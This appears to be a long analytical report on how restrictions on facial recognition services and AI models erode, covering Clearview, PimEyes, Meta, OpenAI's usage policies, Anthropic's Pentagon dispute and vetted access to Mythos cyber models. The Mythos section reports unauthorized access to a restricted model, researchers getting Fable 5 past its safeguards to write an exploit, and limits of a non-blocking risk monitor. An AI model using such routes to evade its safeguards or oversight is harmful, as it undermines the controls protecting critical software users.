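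The written safeguards have improved, however. Clearview must send CBP a monthly report with each user's name, logins and number of searches, so CBP managers, unlike ICE managers in 2020, should not have to ask around to learn who is using the tool. CBP has stated that it takes no enforcement action based solely on a Clearview lead. It is unclear whether the agency has completed the privacy review that the contract anticipates. CBP published no condition that its 2025 trials had to meet before it expanded them, so the expansion counts as erosion of the earlier, narrower use, again through customer demand.

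The Bureau of Indian Affairs also had Clearview running months before it published a notice seeking six accounts for missing-person cases, according to *Clearview AI operational at BIA months before new facial recognition procurement* (Kimery, 2026). Not every customer expands its use, however. An Army special operations command bought a one-year license for five users in 2025 and kept the number at five when it renewed for up to four years, Biometric Update reported.

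### PimEyes: a rule to search only for yourself

PimEyes is a face search engine that anyone can use. Two graduates of a university in Wrocław, Poland, started it as a hobby project, and at first they openly offered it for searching for other people. CNN Business' *Anyone can use this powerful facial-recognition tool — and that’s a problem* found from archived copies that in October 2018 the website told visitors to upload a photo of whomever they wanted to look for, with Angelina Jolie, Rihanna and Donald Trump as examples. The founders also ran a service called Catfished, which suggested running a search on "your crush."

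PimEyes changed how it presented its site within a few weeks in the summer of 2020. In June, several news outlets reported that stalkers could use PimEyes. Two days after the first report, a passage inviting police investigators to use the site disappeared. At the end of the month, the home page still suggested searches for celebrities such as Oprah Winfrey. After two reporters from the German site netzpolitik.org sent the company questions, the home page began urging visitors to protect their privacy by uploading their own photo. Laufer and Meineck's *A Polish company is abolishing our anonymity* describes the company adding a box that users had to tick to confirm that the face was theirs.

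On paper, this is one of the strictest possible allowlists, since each user may search for only one person. Press attention, rather than customers, led to this narrower scope.

PimEyes could not enforce the rule because it had no way to tell whose face a user was uploading. Laufer and Meineck tested this with members of the German parliament. They took screenshots of 94 politicians speaking on parliamentary television, shrank the heads to the size of stamps, and sent them all to PimEyes from one account through its programming interface. PimEyes did not block the searches, and in under five minutes it returned more than 2,500 links. It found other photos of the right person in 93 of the 94 cases.

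After the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, several Twitter users said they had used PimEyes to try to identify rioters. The company told CNN Business that it knew about these searches and that they violated its terms, but that it could not prevent them.

PimEyes's prices also make little sense under the rule. In 2020 a premium customer could set alerts for 25 different faces, and the company offered a discount for 100 million searches a month. PimEyes explained that several photos of one person improve the results, but Laufer and Meineck noticed that a single alert already accepted several photos. By 2021 a business could buy unlimited searches and 500 alerts for $299.99 a month.

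In *The user is the stalker, not the search engine*, netzpolitik.org asked Giorgi Gobronidze, a Georgian security scholar who had bought PimEyes, how the company would know whether a customer had permission to search for three friends. "We don't know this and we don't check it," he answered. He argued that verifying identities would require collecting far more personal information and would turn the company into "a data accumulating monster."

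This argument is serious but not decisive. PimEyes already compares faces, so it could ask for a live selfie, check it against the uploaded photo and then delete it. That would stop someone who had only a snapshot of a stranger, though not every determined cheat. PimEyes would probably also lose some of its best customers. Gobronidze said that about 150 subscribers had the most expensive plan, at around €370 a month, and that they included investigative journalists, leading media agencies and groups that fight human trafficking. Most of them are presumably searching for other people, which the self-search rule forbids, even though many may be doing valuable work.

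Gobronidze did not seem to take the rule literally either. "I can look up my grandfather or neighbour, that's not a problem," he told the interviewer. His staff instead watched for signs of abuse. If a man uploaded pictures of ten different women in a day, they would conclude that he was stalking them, and they treated 1,200 searches in a day as evidence of a shared account. The company had recently banned 25 users of the top plan. Although its terms of service contained an allowlist, PimEyes in practice used a blocklist, allowing any search that did not look suspicious.

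The form of erosion here is breach, and the main route is customer demand. No one needs a jailbreak to defeat a tick box.

### Children's faces and the Senate letter

PimEyes has enforced one restriction with software, a block on searches for children's faces that it introduced in October 2023 after the New York Times reported on the dangers that AI poses to children. According to Malwarebytes' *Face search engine PimEyes stops searches of children’s faces* (2023), an AI system estimates whether the face in an uploaded photo belongs to a minor and refuses the search if so, with an exemption for human rights organizations that work on children's issues. PimEyes had already banned more than 200 accounts for inappropriate searches of children.

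PimEyes admitted that its age filter was less accurate with teenagers, and the New York Times found that its accuracy also depended on the angle of the photo. This is a weakness because older teenagers are hard to tell from adults and are likely targets for stalkers. Still, a user who wants to search for a young child now has to get past a filter instead of ticking a box. PimEyes could build this filter because a photo gives some evidence of a person's age, though not of whether that person is the one searching.

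Two years later, PimEyes had nothing similar in place for adults. On September 17, 2025, US Senator Blackburn of Tennessee wrote to Gobronidze about activists who had used PimEyes to identify at least 20 ICE officers (Blackburn, 2025). One of them, Dominick Skinner, had said the software could identify a masked officer if about 35% of the face was visible. Blackburn quoted PimEyes's terms of service, under which "any search pertaining to other individuals is strictly prohibited" and the company takes "all necessary measures" to protect people. She asked what those measures were.

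She also pointed out that PimEyes requires a government identity document from people who want their face removed from its results, but not from people who want to run a search. That undercuts Gobronidze's objection to collecting identity documents, because the company was already collecting them from the people it was supposed to protect.

Twelve days before Blackburn wrote, ICE had signed its contract with Clearview to identify people who assault its officers. Each side could now look up the other, ICE through Clearview's restricted service and the other side through a public service whose restriction did not work.

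### Rival face search sites

If PimEyes started checking its users, they could go elsewhere. *How 9 facial recognition services handle images, disclose ownership, and more* (Silverman, May 2025) examined nine online face search services, including Lenso.ai and ProFaceFinder. Some would not disclose who owned them, and one was based in Iran. An American or European regulator would have trouble enforcing anything against a company like that. In his own defense, Gobronidze told netzpolitik.org that if PimEyes disappeared "there will still be copies out there."

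These sites also weaken the limits on Clearview. The settlement stops a shop from getting Clearview's database, but a security guard there can open a PimEyes account in a few minutes. PimEyes is only a partial replacement, however. It said in 2023 that it had nearly 3 billion faces, while Clearview now advertises more than 60 billion images. The figures count different things, but the gap is probably large. PimEyes also says it does not collect from social media, where many people have most of their photos, although Laufer and Meineck found pictures from Instagram, YouTube and TikTok in its results in 2020.

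FindFace, a Russian face search service, restricted access over time rather than expanding it. It became known in 2016 for matching strangers' photos to profiles on the social network VKontakte, and people used it to identify and harass sex workers. By 2021 its owners offered it only to businesses and governments. This stopped members of the public from using FindFace to identify strangers, but by then PimEyes was selling a similar service to anyone with a credit card.

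### Meta: a shutdown and a narrow return

Facebook spent about a decade matching faces in its users' photos, mainly to suggest whom to tag. In November 2021 its parent company, which had just renamed itself Meta, announced that it would shut the system down and delete the face data of more than a billion people. Facebook had already agreed to pay $650 million to settle a lawsuit over the feature, brought under the same Illinois act that the ACLU used against Clearview.

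Meta brought back face matching in October 2024 for a short list of subjects and tasks. Scammers often use a celebrity's picture to make an ad for a fake investment look trustworthy. When Meta suspected an ad of doing this, it would compare the face in the ad with the celebrity's Facebook and Instagram profile pictures, and block the ad if the faces matched and the ad was a scam. Meta planned to enroll about 50,000 public figures, who could opt out, and said it would delete the face data after each comparison. It also began testing video selfies to let ordinary users recover accounts they had been locked out of. Meta checks that the person in the selfie is the person in the profile pictures, a check that PimEyes declines to make.

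Meta kept its scam ad checks out of Britain and the European Union until it had talked to regulators there. In March 2025 it extended the checks to both but required public figures there to opt in, a stricter consent rule than the first users had. This is formal widening, since the list of places grew, but the talks with regulators and the stricter rule make it closer to planned widening than anything in the history of Clearview or PimEyes. It is not a clear case of planned widening because Meta did not publish a test that the first phase had to pass.

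Face recognition in Meta's smart glasses would be a much larger change than matching celebrities' faces in scam ads. The celebrities have a clear interest in being matched, and the result goes to Meta's own reviewers. The glasses would check the face of whoever walked past and give the result to the wearer.

In early June 2026, WIRED reported that the Meta AI app, which works with Meta's smart glasses, contained code for an unreleased feature called NameTag, which seemed designed to identify people seen through the camera. *Meta's smart glasses face-recognition plans may be further along than you realize* (Horne, 2026) explained that Meta had added core components as early as January, though the feature did not appear to be switched on. Meta said it was only exploring the technology. *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Meta removed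 the code a day after WIRED's report, by which time the app was on 50 million phones. *Meta quietly removes face-recognition code from its smart glasses app* (Miller, 2026) also reported the removal.

The list had not eroded, because Meta removed the code before releasing the feature. But the episode fits the argument that allowlists erode when expanding them takes less work. Much of the work of building NameTag was apparently done before Meta had announced any decision to offer it, and the people who would use it already had the app on their phones. Meta can also put the code back in the next update, whereas in 2021 it made reversal harder by deleting the face data.

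### What case histories can establish

These histories best establish the order of events. Without dated logs and emails, Clearview would appear to be a police tool that later spread to shops, and ICE's purposes would appear to have expanded with each contract.

Motive is harder to establish because few organizations leave a record of it that outsiders can get. ICE staff left one in June 2019, when they wrote that they might want to use Clearview for other kinds of cases. PimEyes introduced its self-search rule just after reporters began asking questions, which suggests that it wanted to deflect them, but the company did not answer when CNN Business asked why it had changed its focus.

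We can't tell from these cases how common erosion is. We know about Clearview's customers because somebody leaked the logs, and about ICE's emails because campaigners went to court. Reporters looked at PimEyes because it was alarming. Suppose 50 companies restrict a face search product to an allowlist, and journalists investigate only the three that seem to be in trouble. Their articles would be the same whether the other 47 allowlists had held for years or had all failed unnoticed.

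## Policy documents: how the permitted uses of OpenAI's API and other AI services changed

The public learned how Clearview's customers used its service only through leaks and lawsuits, but most AI companies publish their rules and revise them often. Anyone can compare two dated versions to see which uses the company began to permit or forbid. Old versions survive in web archives, copies that customers saved, and the changelogs that some companies keep.

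It is more informative to compare how two versions of a policy treat a use that neither mentions than to count their prohibitions. A company that approves each use individually hardly needs a list of forbidden ones, because it can refuse. Once it stops approving uses, it has to write down everything it wants to prevent, so its list of prohibitions may grow on the same day that it opens the service to far more people.

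### OpenAI's API: from approved uses to forbidden ones

OpenAI released its first commercial product, an API for the text model GPT-3, in private beta in June 2020. In an announcement updated that September, OpenAI said it would prevent misuse by limiting access to "approved customers and use cases." Developers had to apply for access, then pass a review before releasing their apps to the public. Reviewers asked whether OpenAI already supported the app's kind of use, how open-ended the app was, and who would use it.

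According to Packt's *Going live*, part of a handbook for GPT-3 developers, OpenAI required approval before an app went live, and counted it as live once it served more than five people, even if they were all colleagues. A developer who went live without approval could lose access permanently. Another part of the handbook, *Understanding use case guidelines*, advised that the only way to find out whether OpenAI would allow an app was to submit it.

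OpenAI did publish some guidance, which sorted uses by how likely it was to approve them. *Confused with the use case guideline*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, quotes the entry for apps that summarize text. OpenAI "sometimes" approved these if they accepted no more than a paragraph of 150 tokens, or about 110 words. A developer asked whether the limit applied to everything a user pasted in or only to each request. The developer took the reply to mean that an app might be approved even if it split a 600-token passage into four and summarized each piece, in which case the limit restricted very little.

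OpenAI removed these requirements one at a time. The changelog in OpenAI's *Usage policies* gives exact dates for the last two steps.

| From | What a developer had to do before launching an app to the public |
|---|---|
| June 2020 | Apply for access to the API, then wait for OpenAI to approve the app |
| November 18, 2021 | Sign up without a waitlist, then wait for OpenAI to approve the app |
| October 25, 2022 | Submit the app, but launch without waiting for approval |
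| November 9, 2022 | Follow the usage policies; no submission or registration |

OpenAI introduced a blocklist before it removed the allowlist. When it dropped the waitlist, OpenAI (2021) published nine categories of forbidden content, including hate, spam, political campaigning and malware. For the next eleven months, developers had to avoid this content and also get OpenAI's approval for their apps. After November 9, 2022, only the blocklist remained. By the end of that year, a developer could immediately launch an app based on an idea nobody at OpenAI had considered, which would have required waiting for permission in 2020.

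Three weeks later OpenAI released ChatGPT. The company had warned in 2020 that apps were especially open to misuse if they let people generate large amounts of text from any prompt. ChatGPT let anyone with an account do roughly that, although OpenAI had trained the model to refuse some requests and could monitor how people used it.

Much of the press dated the end of review to March 2023 because OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT and Whisper APIs*, published that month, listed it among the changes of the previous six months. The changelog dates it four months earlier. Estimating how fast allowlists erode from news stories would therefore introduce a four-month error, which is large for a process that took 29 months.

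In 2020 OpenAI said it would allow more uses as it gained experience, but it set no condition that outsiders could check. The change therefore counts as erosion rather than planned expansion.

### The reasons OpenAI gave

OpenAI attributed the end of the waitlist to progress on safety, including models that followed instructions better and a free content filter for developers. It said better automated monitoring had made it possible to end review too. Engadget's *OpenAI will let developers build ChatGPT into their apps* reported a second reason for ending review, that "the overwhelming majority of apps were approved".

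These reasons are sensible, but OpenAI's announcements did not include the figures needed to judge them: how often the filter missed harmful text, how many bad apps OpenAI's reviewers had stopped, and how many of those the new monitoring would have caught.

A high approval rate does not necessarily mean that OpenAI's review had little effect. If developers had submitted 20,000 apps and OpenAI had approved 95% of them, it would still have refused 1,000. The review would also have deterred some developers with bad intentions from applying, and some approved apps would have passed only because their developers had added limits to satisfy the reviewers.

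OpenAI also had commercial reasons to end the queue. It was under pressure to earn money after a multibillion-dollar investment from Microsoft, and software can check many more apps than human reviewers can. In August 2021, three months before OpenAI dropped its waitlist, the Israeli company AI21 Labs opened a comparable language model to anyone who signed up. OpenAI's announcements did not mention competitors. Since 2025, however, its safety framework has allowed it to relax some requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model without similar safeguards. The timing is consistent with pressure from rivals, but also with OpenAI simply having finished its filter that autumn.

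The general API still works by blocklist, while OpenAI has put some of its riskiest cyber and biology capabilities behind vetted access.

### Real faces in DALL·E 2

OpenAI went through the same process faster with DALL·E 2, an image generator it introduced to a small group in April 2022. At first it did not let users edit photos of real people's faces because of the risk of deepfakes (realistic fake images of real people). On September 19 it told users they could now do so. It said that people had asked to try out hairstyles and outfits on themselves, that a reconstructive surgeon wanted to show patients what to expect from an operation, and that its safety system had improved.

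Nine days later, OpenAI dropped the waitlist. *DALL·E now available without waitlist* again credited stronger filters and new ways to detect misuse without giving error rates. By then, according to OpenAI (2022), more than 1.5 million people were using the service to make over 2 million images a day. Stability AI had released Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image generator, in late August. People could then edit a stranger's face on their own computers, so OpenAI's ban had lost much of its effect about a month before OpenAI lifted it.

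The new rule required users to have the consent of the people in their photos, but OpenAI could check this no better than PimEyes could with its tick box.

### Public figures

OpenAI reversed its default for public figures. In 2023 its next image model, DALL·E 3, declined requests that named a public figure. In March 2025 OpenAI released a new image generator in ChatGPT that could depict adult public figures unless they opted out. Joanne Jang, who then led its work on model behavior, argued that OpenAI should not decide who was important enough to deserve special protection, and that blanket refusals blocked satire and education.

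Jang's argument is a fair objection to a list of protected celebrities, but it does not settle which default to use. OpenAI could have avoided ranking people by refusing to depict anyone who had not agreed. An opt-out list requires public figures to learn that it exists and act on it, and they, not OpenAI, bear the consequences if they don't know about it. A technical report released with the image generator included test results for its filters, which the earlier announcements did not. Those tests measured how well the filters caught forbidden images, so they could not show whether permitted pictures of politicians would mislead people.

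Six months later OpenAI chose the opposite default for video, an allowlist of subjects. When it launched the Sora app in September 2025, users could make videos of living people only if those people had recorded themselves and given permission. The rule did not cover historical figures, and users soon made offensive videos of Martin Luther King Jr. In October, after his family objected, OpenAI blocked his likeness and said that representatives of other recently deceased figures could ask for the same.

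OpenAI's general policy, as revised that October, forbids using a person's realistic image or voice without consent in a way that could confuse people about what is authentic. A user can therefore make an obvious caricature of a senator without the senator's consent, but not a convincing fake photo.

### Voice Engine

Voice Engine, which imitates a person's voice from a 15-second recording, stayed limited to an allowlist much longer. OpenAI described it in March 2024 but gave it only to a few partners, including an education company and a hospital group that was helping a patient who had lost her voice. Partners had to get the speaker's consent and tell listeners that the voice was artificial. OpenAI said it would decide later whether to release the model widely, but gave no criteria for the decision.

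A year later it was still limited to selected partners. By early 2026 OpenAI was offering custom voices to eligible business customers, who now had to submit a recording of the speaker giving consent. This gave more customers access, but OpenAI still required approval in advance.

OpenAI kept to its list, but the public could already clone voices with a competitor's tool. ElevenLabs, a voice company, had released one in January 2023, more than a year before OpenAI announced Voice Engine. Within days, people used it to make celebrities appear to say hateful things, and ElevenLabs responded by limiting cloning to paying accounts. OpenAI's caution may have kept an especially good cloning tool from fraudsters, but someone who wanted a passable copy of a voice could still buy one elsewhere.

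### Military and warfare

Until January 10, 2024, OpenAI's usage policies listed "military and warfare" among the forbidden uses. The shorter version published that day dropped the phrase but kept a ban on using OpenAI's services to develop or use weapons. OpenAI said some national security work fitted its mission, such as a project with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to secure open-source software.

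This change shortened OpenAI's list of prohibited uses. For example, the old policy seemed to forbid an army payroll office from using ChatGPT to draft letters because the office was part of the military. The new policy permitted it because the work did not involve weapons. The old wording did turn away harmless users, so OpenAI had a real reason to change it. However, a narrower exception for unarmed work would also have solved this problem, and any later expansion would have required another visible change to the policy.

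In December 2024 OpenAI announced that it would work with Anduril, a weapons company, on defenses against drones. In June 2025 it won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. In February 2026 it agreed to supply models for classified networks, a little over two years after it removed the words "military and warfare" from its usage policy.

OpenAI's general policy became stricter in one way. The October 2025 version forbids use for national security or intelligence purposes unless OpenAI has reviewed and approved it, in effect a small allowlist inside a blocklist. But a customer large enough to negotiate its own contract can get different terms, as the Pentagon's dealings with OpenAI and Anthropic show.

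### Anthropic and "all lawful uses"

Companies rarely publish the changes a customer asked them to make. The dispute between Anthropic and the US Defense Department (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) is an exception because it went to court. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) draws on months of emails and an undisputed account of the decisive meeting.

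The department had used Claude Gov, a version of Anthropic's model for national security customers, since March 2025. Its terms were already looser than the commercial ones. They allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

That fall the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's own AI platform. The department told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses." Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. The dispute is useful here as a detailed record of customer demand, since Anthropic did widen its terms under pressure before it stopped. It is not a case of an allowlist eroding, because the remaining restrictions formed a blocklist.

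Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that today's models are too unreliable to select and attack targets without a human. He also objected to "lawful" as the limit on surveillance, because the government can legally buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI makes it possible to combine them into a full picture of anyone's life.

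The department's spokesperson, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. If that is right, the two exclusions would have restricted it little in practice. Its main objection was to a supplier setting limits at all. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that its concerns were "understandable," but that other vendors "would never hold any veto power" over the department.

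Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, which made him worry that the company might make its software stop working. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Anthropic suggested this was a misunderstanding. A commander has reason to care whether a supplier might withdraw halfway through an operation. That concern supports a guarantee of continued service, but it doesn't obviously require permission for every lawful use.

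Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of defense work, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei pointed out that the threats contradicted each other, because one implied that Claude was dangerous and the other that it was essential. Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the supply chain risk designation.

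### What the rivals accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department that same day. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) says that OpenAI shares Anthropic's two red lines and adds a third, against high-stakes automated decisions. But the contract language OpenAI published begins by permitting use "for all lawful purposes." Its limit on autonomous weapons applies where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control." If the department changed its policy so that some weapon no longer needed human control, this limit would no longer cover that weapon.

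OpenAI replied to this objection in advance, saying that the contract refers to laws and policies as they stand today, so later changes would not loosen it. The published wording only partly supports this, because it cites the department's weapons directive by date but gives no date in the sentence about human control. OpenAI's stronger argument is that it runs the models on its own cloud with its own classifiers and keeps its cleared staff involved, so it can check for forbidden uses and would not have to rely on a promise.

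Critics were not persuaded, and Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage* called the claim about surveillance "misleading at best." On March 2, three days after the first announcement, OpenAI added language that forbids deliberate surveillance of Americans, including with personal data bought from companies. That closes much of the gap Amodei had described, at least for intentional surveillance. The department also agreed that intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a separate contract. These changes narrowed the permitted uses, and they came after public criticism, much as PimEyes's self-search rule had.

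OpenAI also asked the department to offer the same terms to every AI company, and said Anthropic should not be labeled a risk. By May, eight other companies, including Google, Microsoft and SpaceX (which now owns the AI company xAI), had agreed to supply classified networks for "lawful operational use," according to the Department of War's *The War Department Announces Agreements with Leading AI Companies*. Hiru News' *Pentagon reaches agreements with leading AI companies*, a Reuters story, reported that Google's agreement allowed "any lawful government purpose."

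On March 6 the department had ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Just after that period ended, Michael said that about 90% of classified work had moved to other models and that military users preferred OpenAI's newer models (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Michael had led the negotiations against Anthropic, so his praise for its replacements is weak evidence of their quality, but the migration is evidence that the department found them good enough to use.

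This is replacement, in the terms used for allowlists. Anthropic kept its two exclusions, but within about six months they no longer restricted most of the department's classified work. Any remaining restrictions on that work had to come from the contracts with Anthropic's rivals or from the law.

### How the dispute stands

Two federal courts have ruled on two designations, and they disagree about why the government acted. In August 2026, the California court found that officials had illegally punished Anthropic for criticizing them in public. In September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) quotes the appeals court majority, which found that the department acted because Anthropic "refused to agree to a contract term" and noted that years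 of advocacy had brought no earlier reprisal.

If the California court is right, a provider that refused quietly might have lost only the contract, whereas the appeals court's view implies that refusing to widen the terms was enough to bring on the designation. Judge Henderson, who dissented, warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would face the same choice between agreeing to the Secretary's demands and being labeled a national security threat.

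On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026) argued in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree. For now, the department can keep Claude out of its systems.

We can't infer much from this dispute about what happens when an ordinary customer asks for one more use. A bank that dislikes Anthropic's terms can take its business elsewhere, but it cannot use a national security law to make its contractors stop using Claude in their work for it, or threaten to force Anthropic to supply it. The dispute does show how hard a customer can push, and perhaps also how much a provider will endure to keep two exclusions.

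### Changes that narrowed scope

OpenAI prohibited adult content in the same announcement that ended the GPT-3 waitlist. It explained that its system could not yet reliably distinguish harmful from acceptable material, and that it intended to allow some adult content as its filters improved. The announcement gave many more developers access but restricted what they could build, so scoring each policy version only as looser or stricter would miss half of the change.

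Amodei wrote that Anthropic gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue to cut off companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party. The figure is Anthropic's own, from a statement meant to show its loyalty to the United States, but the decision is still evidence against the simplest commercial theory, that a provider never turns down a paying customer. These customers were easier to exclude because they were unpopular in Washington. Anthropic's refusal to the Pentagon is a better test of principle, because the company lost a powerful ally as a result.

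### Wording and use

A policy document records what a provider promised or demanded. Actual use can be narrower or wider than the wording permits, and the court record about Claude has an example of each.

In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the CDC's requests. Anthropic later agreed that the work suited the agency's mission and helped make it possible. Someone reading only the contract would have thought the CDC could use Claude for this work months before it could.

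Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the two exclusions in the Pentagon's terms and could not directly see what the department did with Claude, so the department could have violated the exclusions repeatedly without the company finding out. Claude Gov included a monitor that scored the risk of each prompt, but the monitor could not block anything, and Anthropic had no access to the scores.

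OpenAI's arrangement should let it see more of how its tools are used, but outsiders cannot check what it sees. The Intercept (2026) complained that OpenAI offered no proof that its limits worked. In July 2026, the Office of Senator Warren's *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026) objected that the department had released "no meaningful information" about the contractual limits and had not told Congress how it was using the tools. The published rules therefore show when OpenAI or Anthropic permitted a new military use, but not when military personnel first tried it.

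## Program records: vetted access to cyber and biology models in 2026

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI limited their models' strongest hacking and biology capabilities to vetted users, and announced the main changes to who had access. Readers can use these announcements to trace an allowlist from its first day. Anthropic's record for its Mythos models is the most complete.

| Date in 2026 | Change |
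|---|---|
| April 7 | About 50 organizations can use Mythos Preview |
| June 2 | Anthropic announces about 150 more |
| June 9 | Everyone can use Fable 5, which blocks dual-use cyber work and most biology; existing partners can move to Mythos 5, without the cyber blocks |
| June 12 | After a US government order, Anthropic shuts off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone |
| June 26 to July 1 | Selected US organizations regain Mythos 5, then the public regains Fable 5 |
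| August 21 | Business customers can have Mythos 5 scan their code, but cannot prompt it |
| September | Everyone can use Fable 5.1 to find software flaws, but not to write exploits |
| October 6 | Security professionals can apply for Mythos 5.1 at one of three tiers |
| November 30 | Verified US public-sector teams can use Mythos 5.2 in a government cloud |

Anthropic loosened its limits on users, tasks and outputs at different times, and only some of these changes count as erosion, even though the table looks like steady growth with an interruption in June.

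### The first 50 organizations

Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). The model found a flaw that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Working on its own, it also combined several flaws in Linux to take complete control of a machine.

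Anthropic gave the model to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. They were to use it to find and fix flaws before attackers had anything similar.

Anthropic also said in the announcement that it did not plan to release Mythos Preview to the public, but hoped eventually to release models of the same class. It first needed to make progress on safeguards that "detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs." It planned to try these first on a less dangerous model from its Opus line.

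This is more specific than OpenAI's promise in 2020 to allow more uses of GPT-3 as the company gained experience. Outsiders could check whether Anthropic tried the safeguards on Opus first, but not whether the safeguards had become good enough, because Anthropic set no maximum failure rate.

### A breach on launch day

Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum got into Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it and had used it regularly in the two weeks since. Bloomberg relied on an unnamed source and on documents it had seen. Citing Bloomberg, Quiroz-Gutierrez's *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (2026) added that one member worked for an Anthropic contractor and that the group had not used the model for cyberattacks.

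Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorized access "through one of our third-party vendor environments." It did not say whether the report was true.

If it was, the list of users failed on its first day. Access reportedly came through one of Anthropic's own suppliers rather than a jailbreak or any of the other common routes, so vetting the partners more carefully would not have helped.

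David Lindner, the security chief at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak "was bound to happen." He estimated that thousands of people at the partner companies could use the model, and thought each additional person made a leak more likely. As a hypothetical example, if 3,000 people have access and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance per month of letting in an outsider, the chance of at least one breach in a month is about 26%. With 12,000 people, it is about 70%.

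Lindner also concluded that if a random forum could get in, China already had. That is a guess, since a member of the forum reportedly had an inside connection and we can't tell from the episode whether a foreign government had one too.

### From June 2 to June 9

The 150 organizations that Anthropic added in June came from more than 15 countries and included suppliers of power, water and health care. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026), the new members reportedly included NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA. Anthropic estimated that for most partners, a major attack on their software could affect more than 100 million people. Each new member had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access.

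This expansion quadrupled the number of organizations but did little to loosen the criteria for joining. Like the existing members, the new ones ran or maintained systems that very many other people depended on.

In the same announcement, Anthropic wrote that a general release of Mythos-level abilities would need "highly robust safeguards" that neither it nor, as far as it knew, anyone else had yet developed. One week later, it released Fable 5 to the public and called the model's safeguards "robust enough for a general release." The move from a handful of organizations to everyone had taken 63 days, and Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out how quick it was.

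Anthropic's launch documents credit several months of improvement and mention no breakthrough in that week. They describe a new set of classifiers that cover far more ground than earlier ones. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that in the month before the launch, the company doubled the number of people working on cyber safeguards by moving staff from other teams. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the company had testers attack those safeguards in the weeks before the launch. So on June 2, Anthropic was probably already testing the safeguards it said it had yet to develop.

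The two statements can still be read as compatible. On June 2 Anthropic said the difficulty was making safeguards both strong and precise, and for the launch it gave up on precision. Fable 5's classifiers passed any request they detected about cybersecurity, and most about biology and chemistry, to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. They caught many harmless requests, and Anthropic admitted they were stricter than it would have liked. The public therefore got Mythos-level programming and writing, but not Mythos-level hacking, which Anthropic kept for vetted partners under the name Mythos 5.

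A less charitable reading is that Anthropic lowered its standard for the safeguards because it wanted to sell the model. Nolan (2026) noted in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* that the release came just over a week after Anthropic confidentially filed to go public. The timing is weak evidence at most, since a company about to go public also has a lot to lose from a disaster.

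The release does not clearly pass the test for planned widening, because no result would have obliged Anthropic to wait. Anthropic had stated a condition in April and put cyber safeguards on its Opus models first, as it had said it would. It also had outsiders test the Fable 5 safeguards, although the UK AI Security Institute made some progress toward a general jailbreak in a brief trial. That is a better record than OpenAI had when it opened its API. But Anthropic alone decided what "robust enough" meant, and did so after seeing the results.

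### The June directive

On June 12, three days after the launch, Anthropic received a US government order to cut off every foreign national from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those inside the United States and Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide to the order, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they needed such checks.

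The government's letter gave no details of its concern. Anthropic later said that Amazon researchers had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify some software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. It also said that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws when it repeated the work with them. If Anthropic is right, the order took a model away from everyone because of an ability already available elsewhere. But this account comes from the company that lost its product, and the government did not publish its own.

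On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organizations, more than 100 according to The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to 'trusted' US organizations* (2026). It lifted the order on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day with an extra classifier. Anthropic said the classifier would also block harmless programming requests more often. By then, Anthropic had promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards for testing.

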